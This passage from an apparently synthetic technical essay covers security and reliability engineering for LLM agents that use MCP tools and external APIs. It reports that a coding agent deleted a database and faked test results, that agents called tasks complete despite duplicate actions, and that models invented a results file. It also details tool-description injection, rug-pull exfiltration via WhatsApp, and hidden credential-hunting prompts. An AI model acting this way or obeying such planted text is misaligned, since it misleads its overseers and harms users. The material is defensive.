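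Whether an hour of 429 errors belongs under ASI08 is debatable. Velida would include it. In his example, which involves only one agent, the model's provider sends a 429, the agent retries and uses more tokens, the conversation times out, and the user resubmits the request, doubling the load. Snyk reads the entry as excluding failures that stay within one agent, and the release-candidate definition also refers to interlinked agents. On that narrower reading, an outage that only stops one employee from booking a flight has no code in either agentic list.

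The difficulty with the false exchange rate is that the error need not spread from agent to agent. If all five agents read the rate directly from the currency service, they make the same mistake because they share a source, which engineers call a common-cause failure. OWASP recommends protecting multi-agent systems by having several agents confirm an important decision, but five agents with the same false rate will all confirm a decision based on it. A second source for the rate would reveal the mistake, provided it doesn't take its data from the first.

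### Where ordinary instability belongs

The third column is so empty because *Threats and Mitigations* is a threat model, and OWASP defines threat modeling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective", so most T entries begin with an attacker. However, misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) can arise without malicious input, and one scenario under supply chain attacks has no attacker. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. OWASP blames poor separation between testing and production, tools without a sandbox and unvalidated prompts. The incident is worth including, but it is a strange example of a supply chain attack.

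Instability fits better under OWASP's general Top 10 for web applications. Its 2025 edition has an entry, A10, on mishandling exceptional conditions, such as errors that a program ignores or treats as success. AppSecEngineer, a training company, advises developers to treat the services they call as unreliable by default and to stop calling one that keeps failing. Both A10 and the API list's entry on unsafe consumption describe weaknesses in the operator's own program, so they apply whatever caused the bad reply. If the booking program has no timeout, it has the same flaw whether the flight service is overloaded or hostile.

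Neither entry covers everything that a category for unstable services would. If an API returns yesterday's price, the response can pass every format check, and a program that accepts it hasn't mishandled any exceptional condition it could have recognised. Web developers also wrote these entries for ordinary code, and neither addresses a model that reads a clear error message and invents a fare anyway.

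### The dependability taxonomy

Dependability engineers first ask what happened to the service and consider intent later. Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr set out the standard scheme in their 2004 paper, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. In this scheme, a fault can lead to an error, meaning a wrong internal state, and the error becomes a failure once the system's service is no longer correct.

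When the currency service returns a stale exchange rate, its neglected cache is the fault, the old rate stored there is the error, and the wrong reply to the booking agent is the failure. That reply is an external fault for the agent. The wrong euro price it puts into the model's context is an error, and the resulting purchase of a ticket above the €800 limit is a failure. Breaking the event into steps shows where a control could act. The currency service could refresh its cache, the operator's program could reject rates older than an hour, or the payment tool could compare the price with a second rate before paying.

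Besides the familiar distinctions of timing, content and persistence, the scheme separates consistent failures, which look the same to every user, from inconsistent ones, which differ between users. This is useful for shared services. If all the company's agents receive a rate of 0.84, the service probably has one bad value. If only one customer receives it, the cause may be a single broken server or someone targeting that customer.

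The scheme does include intent, classifying faults as malicious or non-malicious and as deliberate or accidental. But these labels give little information about an attacker's aims, access or likely response to a new defence. The scheme is also a poor fit for prompt injection. A flight service that returns accurate fares on time, along with a hostile note written by someone else, has arguably delivered correct service. The failure occurs in the agent, and the fault is that a model can mistake data for instructions. That description is accurate, but ASI01 is more useful to someone looking for a defence.

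### Separate lists or one register

There are good reasons to limit security lists to adversarial threats. An operator can estimate the frequency of timeouts from past calls, but an attacker reacts to what the operator does. If the operator starts checking exchange rates against a second source, a stale cache will go on producing the same errors, while an attacker may target fare notes instead. A register ranked by past frequency would put outages near the top and an attack that has never happened at the bottom, however much damage it could do. Outages and attacks also call for different responses. After an outage the company may only need to wait, but after an attack it has to revoke credentials, preserve evidence and find out what else the attacker reached. Leaving out non-adversarial failures also keeps the list short, which is part of what makes a list of ten useful.

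The best argument for a combined register is that when a false rate arrives, nobody yet knows whether an attack or an error caused it. If the security team records only attacks and the reliability team records only outages and errors, an out-of-date price may be on neither list. Both kinds of threat also need many of the same controls, including timeouts, validation, call limits and second sources, so keeping two registers would mean buying or building some of them twice.

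Separate teams can also undermine each other's work. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a firewall that cleans up a natural-language query and removes context that mattered, so the database silently returns wrong or even sensitive data. A reliability measure can also weaken security. If an engineer adds a backup flight service, bookings continue during an outage, but a second company can now send text to the model. Someone who sees both effects in one place can decide whether the backup is worth the added risk.

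For an operator, then, the better choice is one register organised by event that gives each event an innocent and a hostile explanation. The security team still does a separate adversarial analysis to fill in the hostile explanations, and the OWASP codes stay in the register for looking up controls. The row for a false exchange rate might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Innocent explanation | The currency service has returned an old rate from its cache |
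| Hostile explanation | Someone is altering the rate so that expensive fares pass the limit (T5; ASI08 if several agents rely on it) |
| Immediate response | Stop payments that depend on the rate and get one from an independent source |
| Evidence that would separate the two | Whether the errors affect all bookings or mainly those just over €800 |
| Who decides when to resume | Reliability team for a stale cache; security team if the errors favour particular bookings |

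The immediate response is the same for both explanations, so the program can carry it out before anyone knows the cause.

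## Choosing which services an agent may use and noticing when they change

Some of the hostile explanations in such a register apply only if the operator has connected a service it should have refused. An admission procedure determines which services the agent may use and leaves a record of what the operator approved, which makes later changes easier to notice. The record matters because a service can be harmless when someone reviews it and harmful, or just incompatible, a month later.

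### The admission procedure

Suppose the travel company wants its booking agent to search for flights through an MCP server. The procedure might go like this:

1. Identify who runs the service. The engineer starts from the flight company's own documentation and follows its link to the server, instead of searching a public directory for the name. If a third party wrote the server, the engineer has two organisations to check.
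2. Review the code or the contract. If the server will run on the travel company's machines, the engineer reads its code and looks at the libraries it uses. If it runs elsewhere, there is usually no code to read, and the contract has to do instead: how much notice the provider gives of changes, how long it supports old versions, whether it reports security incidents and whether it offers a test environment.
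3. Grant the narrowest credentials that work. A key for flight search should not also allow bookings. The current specification from the Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that servers state which permissions they require, which gives the reviewer a list to question.
4. Record the approved version: its number, a checksum of the package, and the full text of every tool description and schema.
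5. Require fresh approval when any of these change. Until someone gives it, the agent keeps using the old version or, if that is impossible, loses the tool.

The review should come before anyone connects the working agent to the service. *Jumping the line* (Trail of Bits, 2025) showed that an MCP server can steer a model through its tool descriptions alone. A reviewer can avoid this by fetching the descriptions with a script that has no model attached.

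### How a malicious tool succeeds

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for an attack through a malicious tool: someone installs the tool, the model selects it during a task, and its code does harm. The attacker usually tricks someone into installing the tool by giving it a useful-sounding name in a public directory. One directory, mcp.so, gathered more than 20,000 tools in roughly its first year, more than anyone could review.

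An agent's model chooses among tools by reading what their makers wrote about them. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how far an attacker can exploit this. They had a language model write a name, description and list of parameters for a malicious tool, and measured how often an agent picked it over ordinary tools. They then had the language model improve on the most popular versions, and repeated the process. The resulting text promoted the tool with words like "comprehensive" but contained no hidden commands, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would have nothing to find.

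Mo and colleagues tried these tools on simulated agents in ten lines of work, using Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o-mini. Each agent held fictional personal details that it was instructed not to disclose. When the attacker knew the agent's line of work and its other tools, the attack succeeded in 81% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Without that knowledge, the rate was 83% for Gemma and 77% for Llama, but only 39% for Qwen and 23% for GPT-4o-mini. Agents that called the tool nearly always gave it the private details it requested. With the better-informed attacker, the three open-weight models still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

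Defences in the prompt helped only a little. Telling the agent to reject suspicious tools lowered the success rate by at most 7 percentage points for the better-informed attacker and by 6 to 22 points for the other. When the tools were offered through MCP, the better-informed attacker still had a success rate of 81% to 88%. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may be harder to fool. The experiment also starts with the malicious tool already among the agent's options. An operator can therefore prevent most of these attacks by approving only one tool for each job, because an attractive description makes little difference when the agent has no alternatives to choose from.

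Hu and colleagues studied the third condition, the harmful code. They asked coding models for tools with one of 13 behaviors, such as sending files to a remote address, deleting database records or stalling for more than a minute. A checking program ran each tool in a controlled environment and rejected it if it didn't work or was too similar to earlier ones, and the model tried again until a tool passed. This succeeded every time for every behavior, with open-weight models whose safety training had been weakened or removed, with the original versions of those models, and with closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the closed models, a working tool cost between one and three cents. The 100% success rate applies only to producing the tools, as the researchers didn't try to get users to install them or agents to select them.

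The researchers also hid the harmful code inside 5,727 real tools, near the start of the main function so it would run on every call. They ran 130 of these tools by hand, and all still did their advertised job. Then they tested six scanners, three of them made for agent tools. The table shows results averaged over the 13 behaviors for two of the scanners and for a combination that raises an alarm if any of the six does.

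| Scanner | Malicious tools missed | Malicious code missed inside real tools | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | Over 99% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | Under 1% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate tools contain hidden malicious code. At these rates, the combination would flag about nine of them and about 650 harmless ones, and an engineer would have to review them all. Cisco's scanner would find only about four of the malicious tools but raise only about six false alarms. It was also very good at detecting some behaviors, catching at least 93% of the standalone tools that sent data to a remote address, misused a stolen key or downloaded a program. That makes it a reasonable low-effort filter, as long as nobody treats a clean result as approval.

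The scanners may be somewhat better than these figures indicate, because legitimate tools also do several of the 13 things. The test for "credential harvesting" was whether a tool read a settings file containing keys, and the test for "database injection" was whether it added a row to a table. A scanner that sees only such a fragment can't determine whether the user wanted it. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing a tool's code with its description, and human reviewers should do the same. A currency converter, for example, has no reason to read a file of passwords. Operators can neither scan nor compare code in this way when a service is remote and they can't see its code.

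### Descriptions that change after approval

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) describes what the company calls a "rug pull", in which a server changes a tool's description after the client has approved it. Six days later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated one. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted MCP server for sending and reading WhatsApp messages, and to a second server, which they controlled, that offered a random fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description of the second server's tool and approved it.

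The second time the fact server started, it supplied a different description, which told the agent to send WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number with the user's chat history attached. The agent did so without calling the fact tool. Clients at the time didn't notify users when a description changed. The agent's software did ask the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the window showed only a short greeting, with the stolen text out of sight to the right. Invariant Labs gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that the attack could work on the software of early 2025. A booking agent has the same weakness, because a server that offers restaurant tips could alter how the agent uses its trusted email service.

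*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes an MCP server called productivity-suite that offered to format and summarize text. It counted each client's tool calls, and after the third it began returning descriptions and prompt templates that told the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried each of the two tools once would have seen nothing wrong. In August 2026, one GitHub account proposed adding the server to other people's projects in 23 pull requests within 74 minutes. When Fogel reviewed them, the projects had closed 19 and merged none, so this campaign seems to have failed at the installation stage.

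There is little evidence so far that changing a description after approval has harmed anyone, but changes to code have done more damage. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, looked in April 2026 for a publicly named victim of a description change made after approval and found none.

### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. According to the security company Koi, the attacker had copied Postmark's genuine MCP server from GitHub. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the attacker controlled.

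ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the package's first appearance to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, so the fifteen good versions that Koi describes as building trust spanned only about two days. ThaiCERT counts 1,643 downloads in total. Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is a guess based on assumptions about how many downloads were in active use and how much email each organisation sent.

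The first step of the admission procedure would have been enough to prevent this incident. Postmark says it had not published an MCP server on npm before then, so anyone who started from its documentation would not have found the package. Because the package's name looked right, an allowlist would have helped only if its entries also identified the publisher.

### What each control misses

OWASP classifies these incidents as supply chain compromise and lists many controls against it, each with a gap that another has to cover.

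| Control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Limits the agent to services that someone has approved | An approved service that later turns harmful |
| Hash of tool descriptions | Reveals any change to the text the model reads | Changed code or data behind the same text |
| Signed releases | Show who published a release and that nobody has altered it since | A harmful release from the genuine signer |
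| Private registry | Limits installation to copies that the company has reviewed and stored | Anything the reviewers overlooked, and all remote services |
| Sandboxed server | Restricts the files and network addresses that a server's code can reach | Hostile descriptions, and misuse of access that the tool needs |
| Authentication | Shows which server the agent has reached and limits its access | Dishonest behavior by the right server |

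A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and changing even one character changes the hash. At approval, the operator's program stores a hash of each tool's name, description and schemas. Whenever the client fetches the list again, the program recalculates the hashes before passing anything to the model, and withholds any tool that doesn't match. The hashes should also cover prompt templates and any other text that the server supplies for the model, since the Deadbugz server altered its prompts as well as its descriptions. The program should put the entries into a fixed order before hashing them, or a harmless change in order will cause a mismatch.

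This would have caught both the WhatsApp demonstration and Deadbugz. It would have missed postmark-mcp, because the server could add a blind copy without changing its description. A sandbox would probably have missed it too. The server needed to connect to Postmark to send email, so even a strict sandbox would have allowed that connection, and the stolen copies went out through it. A sandbox was irrelevant to the WhatsApp demonstration, as Invariant Labs points out, because the attack was in the text and the server's code did nothing unusual. Sandboxes are most useful against behaviors like those in MalTool. The tools Hu and colleagues studied inherit the agent's access to files, including its memory and stored passwords, and a sandbox can block that access for tools that don't need it, such as a currency converter.

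MCP has no built-in signatures for tool definitions. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's draft that is not part of the standard, proposes adding them. Signed definitions would stop someone who breaks into a hosting company from rewriting a description unnoticed, but they wouldn't have stopped Deadbugz, because its author could have signed both versions.

Ordinary companies can already use some of these mechanisms. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that its directory lists over 950 MCP servers and that an administrator can authorise a connector once for a whole organisation. A company can use this feature to give staff access to a handful of services, but it still has to review those services first.

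### How MCP's authentication has changed

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, had no general system for controlling access. A March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1, which lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The user logs in at an authorization server and agrees to certain permissions. The program then receives a temporary code and exchanges it for a token, which it presents with each request. Later revisions have mostly closed ways of stealing or misusing these codes and tokens.

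A malicious server may take a token it receives and use it on another service. In June 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) began requiring clients to name the server for which they want a token. If a hotel server tries the booking agent's token on the payment service, the payment service can detect that the token is meant for the hotel server and refuse it.

The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made narrow permissions more practical by letting an agent start with a few permissions and ask for more when a task requires them. The booking agent could start with permission to search and request permission to buy only when an employee has chosen a flight. According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), the revision also calls for the user's explicit consent before a client installs or runs a server on the user's machine.

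The July 2026 revision addresses the mix-up attack. According to Duende Software (2026), this attack can arise when a client uses several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker causes the client to misidentify the server that issued a code and send an honest server's code to the attacker. The Model Context Protocol (2026) now requires a client to compare the issuer's name in the reply with the one it recorded earlier, and forbids it from reusing one authorization server's credentials with another. However, the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their name, and the client has nothing to compare if they leave it out. An operator should also find out which revision its client and servers follow.

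More work is on the way. Soria Parra (2026), in *The New MCP Roadmap*, lists agent identity among the priorities for future versions.

### A minor release of the flight API

The same record of approved versions also helps with changes that aren't malicious. Suppose the flight service moves from version 2.3 to 2.4. By convention, a change in the second number means existing clients will keep working, but providers sometimes get this wrong.

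Two automatic checks can find the problems. A schema comparison lists the fields and parameters that differ between the old and new versions. A contract test sends fixed requests to the service and checks that the replies still have the properties the operator's program relies on. For this invented release, they might report the following.

| Change in version 2.4 | Schema comparison | Contract test |
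|---|---|---|
| A new optional parameter selects the cabin class | Reports a compatible addition | Passes |
| The field "currency" becomes "currency_code" | Reports a missing field | Fails, because "currency" is absent |
| The filter for refundable fares stops working | Finds nothing | Fails, because the reply includes a non-refundable fare |
| "Price" no longer includes taxes, which have their own field | Reports a compatible addition | Fails if it compares the price with the final charge |

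Renaming the currency field to "currency_code" might not affect the model, which can infer what the new name means. But the ordinary code that enforces the €800 limit depends on the exact name, so it would block every booking or, if carelessly written, skip the check.

The change to the price is more dangerous. The Chicago ticket costs $940, including $230 in tax, but version 2.4 leaves out the tax and reports a price of $710. At €0.90 to the dollar, the agent calculates a cost of €639 and buys the ticket, and the company pays €846. Every field has the right type, and the schema comparison shows only an addition that looks harmless. To catch this, the contract test has to follow a booking in the test environment through to the final charge and check that the charge matches the reported price.

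If the provider offers version 2.4 for testing before it retires 2.3, none of this needs to reach an employee. A nightly job detects that the schema's hash has changed and runs both checks while the agent stays on 2.3. An engineer fixes the program and then has the agent make some test bookings, since Liu and colleagues found that even well-meant changes to descriptions can make agents worse at using a tool. Then someone approves the new version and stores its hashes.

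A contract test covers only what its author thought of, and it is much better at catching careless providers than malicious ones, which can behave well during a test. Comparing schemas can also miss changes, because MCP servers don't have to publish a schema for their results. Without one, the comparison covers only the inputs, so the operator has to save sample replies and compare their fields instead.

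MCP's July 2026 revision includes a change of this kind. It changed the error code for a missing resource from −32002 to −32602, which also means "invalid parameters". A client written for the old code might treat its request as malformed and keep trying variations. The published list of changes did include this one, and the same revision introduced a policy of keeping outdated features for at least twelve months before removing them.

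### Pinning and security fixes

Pinning an approved version protects against bad releases but also keeps out good ones, including security fixes. A company that pinned everything in January and never reviewed those versions would be running software with publicly known weaknesses by summer.

A common compromise is to wait before adopting a new release, so that other people have time to find problems. In the postmark-mcp case, the malicious version appeared on 17 September 2025, and the entry in a public malware database, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), is dated 26 September. A company that waited a week could still have installed it, while one that waited two weeks would have had a warning. A single case can't establish the right delay, and if everyone waited, fewer people would be finding the problems.

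Waiting is a bad idea when a release fixes a serious flaw, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw in older versions. An engineer should instead read the changes and install the new version quickly. This is often feasible, since 88% of the real tools that Hu and colleagues collected have fewer than 100 lines of code, although the libraries they depend on can be far longer. The record of approved versions also helps in an emergency. Koi notes that removing postmark-mcp from npm did not affect copies already installed. A company without such a record would have had to search its machines for them.

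With a remotely hosted service, pinning is often impossible because the provider runs the only copy. A "v2" in the address usually fixes the field names and little else. Of the 23 Deadbugz pull requests, 17 pointed to a remote server, whose owner could have changed its behavior for every user at once. If the source code is available, the operator can run its own copy, but must then install security fixes itself. Otherwise it has to rely on narrow credentials, notice periods in the contract, a hash check whenever the client fetches the tool list, and frequent contract tests. A company that makes forty bookings a week and runs its tests nightly could make about eight bookings at the wrong price before it noticed, compared with one or two if it ran them hourly.

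## Retrying, correcting or giving up after an error

Even a carefully chosen service sometimes returns an error, and handling the error badly can do more harm than the error itself. If the booking agent gives up during a ten-second outage, the employee has no flight. If it repeats a payment that already went through, the company pays for two tickets.

### Four kinds of error

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors into four kinds by what the agent should do next. For the booking agent, they might look like this.

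| Kind of error | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient, and the call is safe to repeat | Flight search returns 503 (Service Unavailable) | Wait, then repeat the same call |
| Fixable | The flight service rejects "Berlin" and asks for an airport code | Correct the argument and call again |
| Unrecoverable | The payment service returns 403 (Forbidden) | Stop and tell the employee |
| Ambiguous | A fare that existed a minute ago returns 404 (Not Found) | Investigate with calls that change nothing |

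A call is safe to repeat if it only reads data or if it is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as making it once. The decision to retry therefore depends on what the call does as well as on the status code. An agent can retry a flight search that returns a 500 (Internal Server Error), but a payment service may have charged the card before returning the same error, so a retry could charge it twice.

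To correct an argument, the agent should change the value identified in the error message and keep the employee's conditions, such as a refundable fare. If a 401 (Unauthorized) error comes from an expired credential, the program can renew the credential once before stopping. After a 403 (Forbidden) error, the agent shouldn't try to get around the refusal, for example by using another employee's card.

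Ordinary software can rarely tell from an error reply what kind of error occurred. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, caused 21 harmless failures on ten MCP servers and examined the machine-readable fields in the results. The fields showed that something had failed in 18 cases and were enough to choose a broad type of response in eight. They never gave a specific cause, a repair or a warning about repeating the call, although the accompanying text often gave more detail about the cause. The sample is small, but operators should expect to write their own list of known errors and responses for each service, and to treat any other error as ambiguous. Every response also needs a limit on attempts, because some faults never clear by themselves.

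### Timeouts and backoff

A timeout is the longest a program will wait for a reply. If it is too short, the program abandons calls that were about to succeed, and if it is too long, the agent stalls. One way to set it is to decide what share of successful calls you are willing to lose. If 99.9% of successful flight searches finish within six seconds, a six-second timeout loses one in a thousand of them. The whole booking needs a deadline too, because fourteen searches could each take the full six seconds.

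Whether it's safe to retry a call that timed out depends on when it timed out. One of the software development kits (SDKs) from Amazon Web Services automatically retries both when it can't connect and when it connects but gets no reply. Both retries are safe for a flight search, but only the first is safe for a payment, because a service that never accepted the connection can't have charged the card.

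Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* lists backoff alongside timeouts and retries as one of Amazon's three essential tools for surviving failures. Backoff means waiting longer after each failure, usually twice as long. Jitter is a random variation in the wait. Without it, a hundred agents that failed at the same moment would all return at the same moment and might overload the service again. A common formula, known as full jitter, is:

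wait = a random number between 0 and min(*c*, *b* × 2ⁿ⁻¹)

Here *b* is the base delay, *c* is the longest delay allowed and *n* is the number of failed attempts. With a base of one second and a maximum of eight, a series of flight searches that each fail immediately might go like this.

| Failed attempts | Longest possible wait | Random wait | Time of next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 0.6 s | 0.6 s |
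| 2 | 2 s | 1.7 s | 2.3 s |
| 3 | 4 s | 1.1 s | 3.4 s |
| 4 | 8 s | 6.2 s | 9.6 s |
| 5 | 8 s | 3.9 s | 13.5 s |

If the service needed ten seconds to restart, the sixth attempt would succeed. A program that stopped after three attempts would have waited at most three seconds in total and given up too early. More attempts cover longer outages, but the program also takes longer to report a permanent fault.

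If the reply includes a Retry-After header, the program should wait at least that long, plus a little jitter. All agents that share an account should obey the same header, or one agent will use up the quota while another waits. The program should cap the wait, because a faulty or hostile server can send a value of a week. If the wait would run past the booking's deadline, the program should try another service or report the problem.

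### How three attempts become 27

Retries multiply when several layers of software make them independently. Suppose the model calls the flight tool three times before reporting failure, the operator's program sends the MCP server three requests for each call, and a library inside the server calls the airline system three times for each request. One failed search then makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the airline. If each takes six seconds to time out, the employee waits 162 seconds, not counting backoff.

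The extra calls also arrive when the service is least able to handle them. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* warns that backlogs of retries can produce metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the original cause has gone. A 2022 version of the AWS guidance suggests allowing no more than one retry in the lower layers and leaving the rest to higher ones. Allowing one retry in each of the two lower layers would reduce the 27 calls to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, and allowing none there would reduce them to three.

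In an LLM agent, though, the top layer is the model, where every attempt costs money and waits are poorly timed. The operator's program is a better place to retry after transient errors. The library underneath tries once per call, and the program calls it up to three times. If all three attempts fail, the model receives a single error saying so. The program can then refuse identical calls for a while, in case the model tries again.

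To apply this, an engineer has to find out which retries are already happening. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the standard mode of its SDKs retries with backoff and jitter, waits less after a network timeout than after a rate limit, and has a retry quota. Retries use up this shared allowance and successful calls refill it, so the SDK stops retrying during a long outage. When AWS announced changes to these settings, it acknowledged that some SDKs had kept retrying through sustained outages, and it scheduled the new defaults for November 2026. An MCP server that updates its SDK may therefore start retrying differently without any change to its own code.

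### A payment that times out after the charge

Suppose the agent has found a refundable ticket for €760. The payment service charges the card, but the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the program times out after 30 seconds. The program can't distinguish this from a request that never reached the service.

An idempotency key solves the problem if the service supports one. The key is a unique label for one intended action, and it works like this:

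1. Before sending anything, the program creates a random key and saves it with the amount and the booking.
2. It sends the payment request with the key. The service charges €760 and stores the key with the result, but the reply gets lost.
3. After the timeout, the program sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service recognises the key and returns the stored result without charging again. If the first request never arrived, it charges the card now.

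If the model changes the price and retries a charge with the same idempotency key, services that follow the payment company Stripe's rules reject the second charge with an error.

Without a key, the agent can check the list of recent charges before it tries again. This works if the first charge is already there, but Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that it can't always work. In one case, the request is lost. In another, it is waiting in a queue and will run ten minutes later. Until then, the list of charges is the same in both cases, so the agent will act the same way. To complete the booking in the first case, it must eventually pay again. If it does so within ten minutes, it will also pay again in the second case, and the company will pay twice. Waiting solves this only if the service guarantees a maximum processing time.

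Li measured how often agents make such mistakes using six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. In the original setup, billing and one social network accepted keys. In a second setup, every action that needed a key accepted one. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate action, combined across four models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash).

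| What happened to the request | Keys on two services | Keys wherever needed |
|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It ran, but the service returned a 500 error | 21% | 6% |
| It ran only after the agent had stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch ran before the timeout | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

In a larger comparison, six frontier models duplicated only 0.5% of actions when the API's reply was lost, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they produced duplicates in 56% of runs, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a request twice, a better model made no difference because there was no error to react to.

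When keys were available, most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without one. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one. The operator's program should therefore create the key and replace any that the model supplies.

If a service doesn't accept keys but guarantees a short processing time, the program can wait that long and then check whether the request went through. When requests always ran after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait raised the share of runs with no duplicate and no missing action to 99%. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even a one-hour wait reached only 84%, whereas automatic keys reached 94% in a fraction of the time. This is a good reason to choose a payment provider that accepts keys. The agent can also ask a person. Frontier agents duplicated fewer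 actions on a service with no way to check (13%) than on services that had a way (28% to 31%), because they usually asked the human operator instead of trusting an outdated list. Li's simulated operator always knew what had happened, but a real one may not.

Automatic retries did the most harm. When the software silently retried timeouts, server errors and rate limits, the share of fully correct runs fell from 72% to 50%. Retrying only 429 and 503 errors did no harm, because in the simulation the requests that returned them had never run. Agents rarely noticed their mistakes and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

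The services were simulated, so these percentages aren't estimates for real payment systems. Li also told the agents to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that an immediate check could resolve, so an ordinary request such as "book me a flight" may lead to more duplicates.

### What the model reads after a failure

When the program can't resolve an error itself, the model has to choose the next step. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) tests this with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. An agent recovers from an explicit error by retrying if the fault is transient. If the fault is permanent, the agent has to use another tool or, if there is none, stop. With a prompt that warned of failures and described ways to recover, nine models recovered from an average of 81% of transient errors but only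 38% of permanent ones. The warning made a large difference for some models. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate on tasks with a transient error from 49% to 75.5%.

Woo and colleagues tested whether it also matters where an error appears. They compared five ways of presenting the same failure to 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For each kind of error, they added a sentence of guidance, such as that retrying after a transient error was likely to succeed.

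| Form | Failed call stays in the conversation | Where the guidance appears |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Yes | Nowhere; the model sees the original error |
| C1 | Yes | At the end of the tool result |
| C2 | No | At the end of the user's earlier message, with a note about the failure |
| C3 | Yes | In a new user message, with the same note |
| C4 | No | In a new user message, with the same note |

In a first study of six models, five retried after at most 37% of transient errors when they saw only the original error. With form C2, all six always retried. But C2 also made Llama models keep calling tools after errors that no call could fix. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of such cases with the original error, 2% with C2 and 100% with C3. C3 was therefore the safest choice overall, though C2 did equally well on these synthetic tasks when the two most affected Llama models were excluded.

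They then built C3 into the software that runs the models and tested it on ToolMaze. The pass rate on explicit errors rose by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. For the smaller models, nearly all the gain came from transient errors, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. On permanent errors, an agent passed by stopping, so a pass there doesn't mean it finished the user's task.

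The change had no measurable effect on a second benchmark, the multi-turn tasks from Kraishan's study (−1.1 and +0.5 points). Woo and colleagues suggest that improving one decision may not change the final result of a long task. The benefits on ToolMaze may therefore not carry over to a booking that takes twenty calls.

Identifying the kind of error correctly seems to matter at least as much as where the guidance appears. The software had to infer the kind from the error text, and gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, none for 66.3% and the wrong guidance for 3.9%. A version that was given the exact kind scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put the guidance in the tool result, usually a weaker position. An operator's program can't identify every cause, but it can use the status code, the service's documentation and a record of whether the call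 was safe to repeat.

The clearest improvement was in honesty about missing permission. Two Qwen models had to fetch data from a service that always refused access. With C3, they reported the problem in all twelve runs. Without it, one reported it in 67% of runs and the other in 50%. In the rest, they wrote a results file, which they must have invented. The test had only six tasks, but a false result like this is serious enough to justify one extra sentence.

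C3 creates a security risk because it copies the service's error text into a user message, which models tend to trust more. A safer design would have the program write the guidance itself and leave the original text in the tool result.

### Error messages that help the model correct a call

For a fixable error, the most useful thing to tell the model is which values would work. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had two small models plan their way through 50 text-based games, with up to four attempts at each. After an invalid plan, the program returned one of several error messages. The numbers of games solved were:

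| Error message | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error | 14 | 8 |
| The location and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus valid commands, in named JSON fields | 36 | 29 |

JSON, a standard data format, made almost no difference, while the list of valid commands more than doubled the number of games solved. With the original error message, raising the limit from four attempts to eight solved no more games on a subset of 15. Both models are much weaker than those that most operators use. If the flight service replies only "invalid origin", the operator's program could add that Berlin's airport code is BER, but only if it knows the valid values.

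Leaving a failed call in the conversation can also make a model more likely to repeat it. According to Woo and colleagues' summary of *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a record of the failed call raised a very small model's chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. Replacing that record with a description of the failure removed most of the effect, but deleting all trace of the attempt led to the most repetition. These models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how a frontier model would behave. Both studies still suggest that the program should keep information about what went wrong.

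### Training a model to recover

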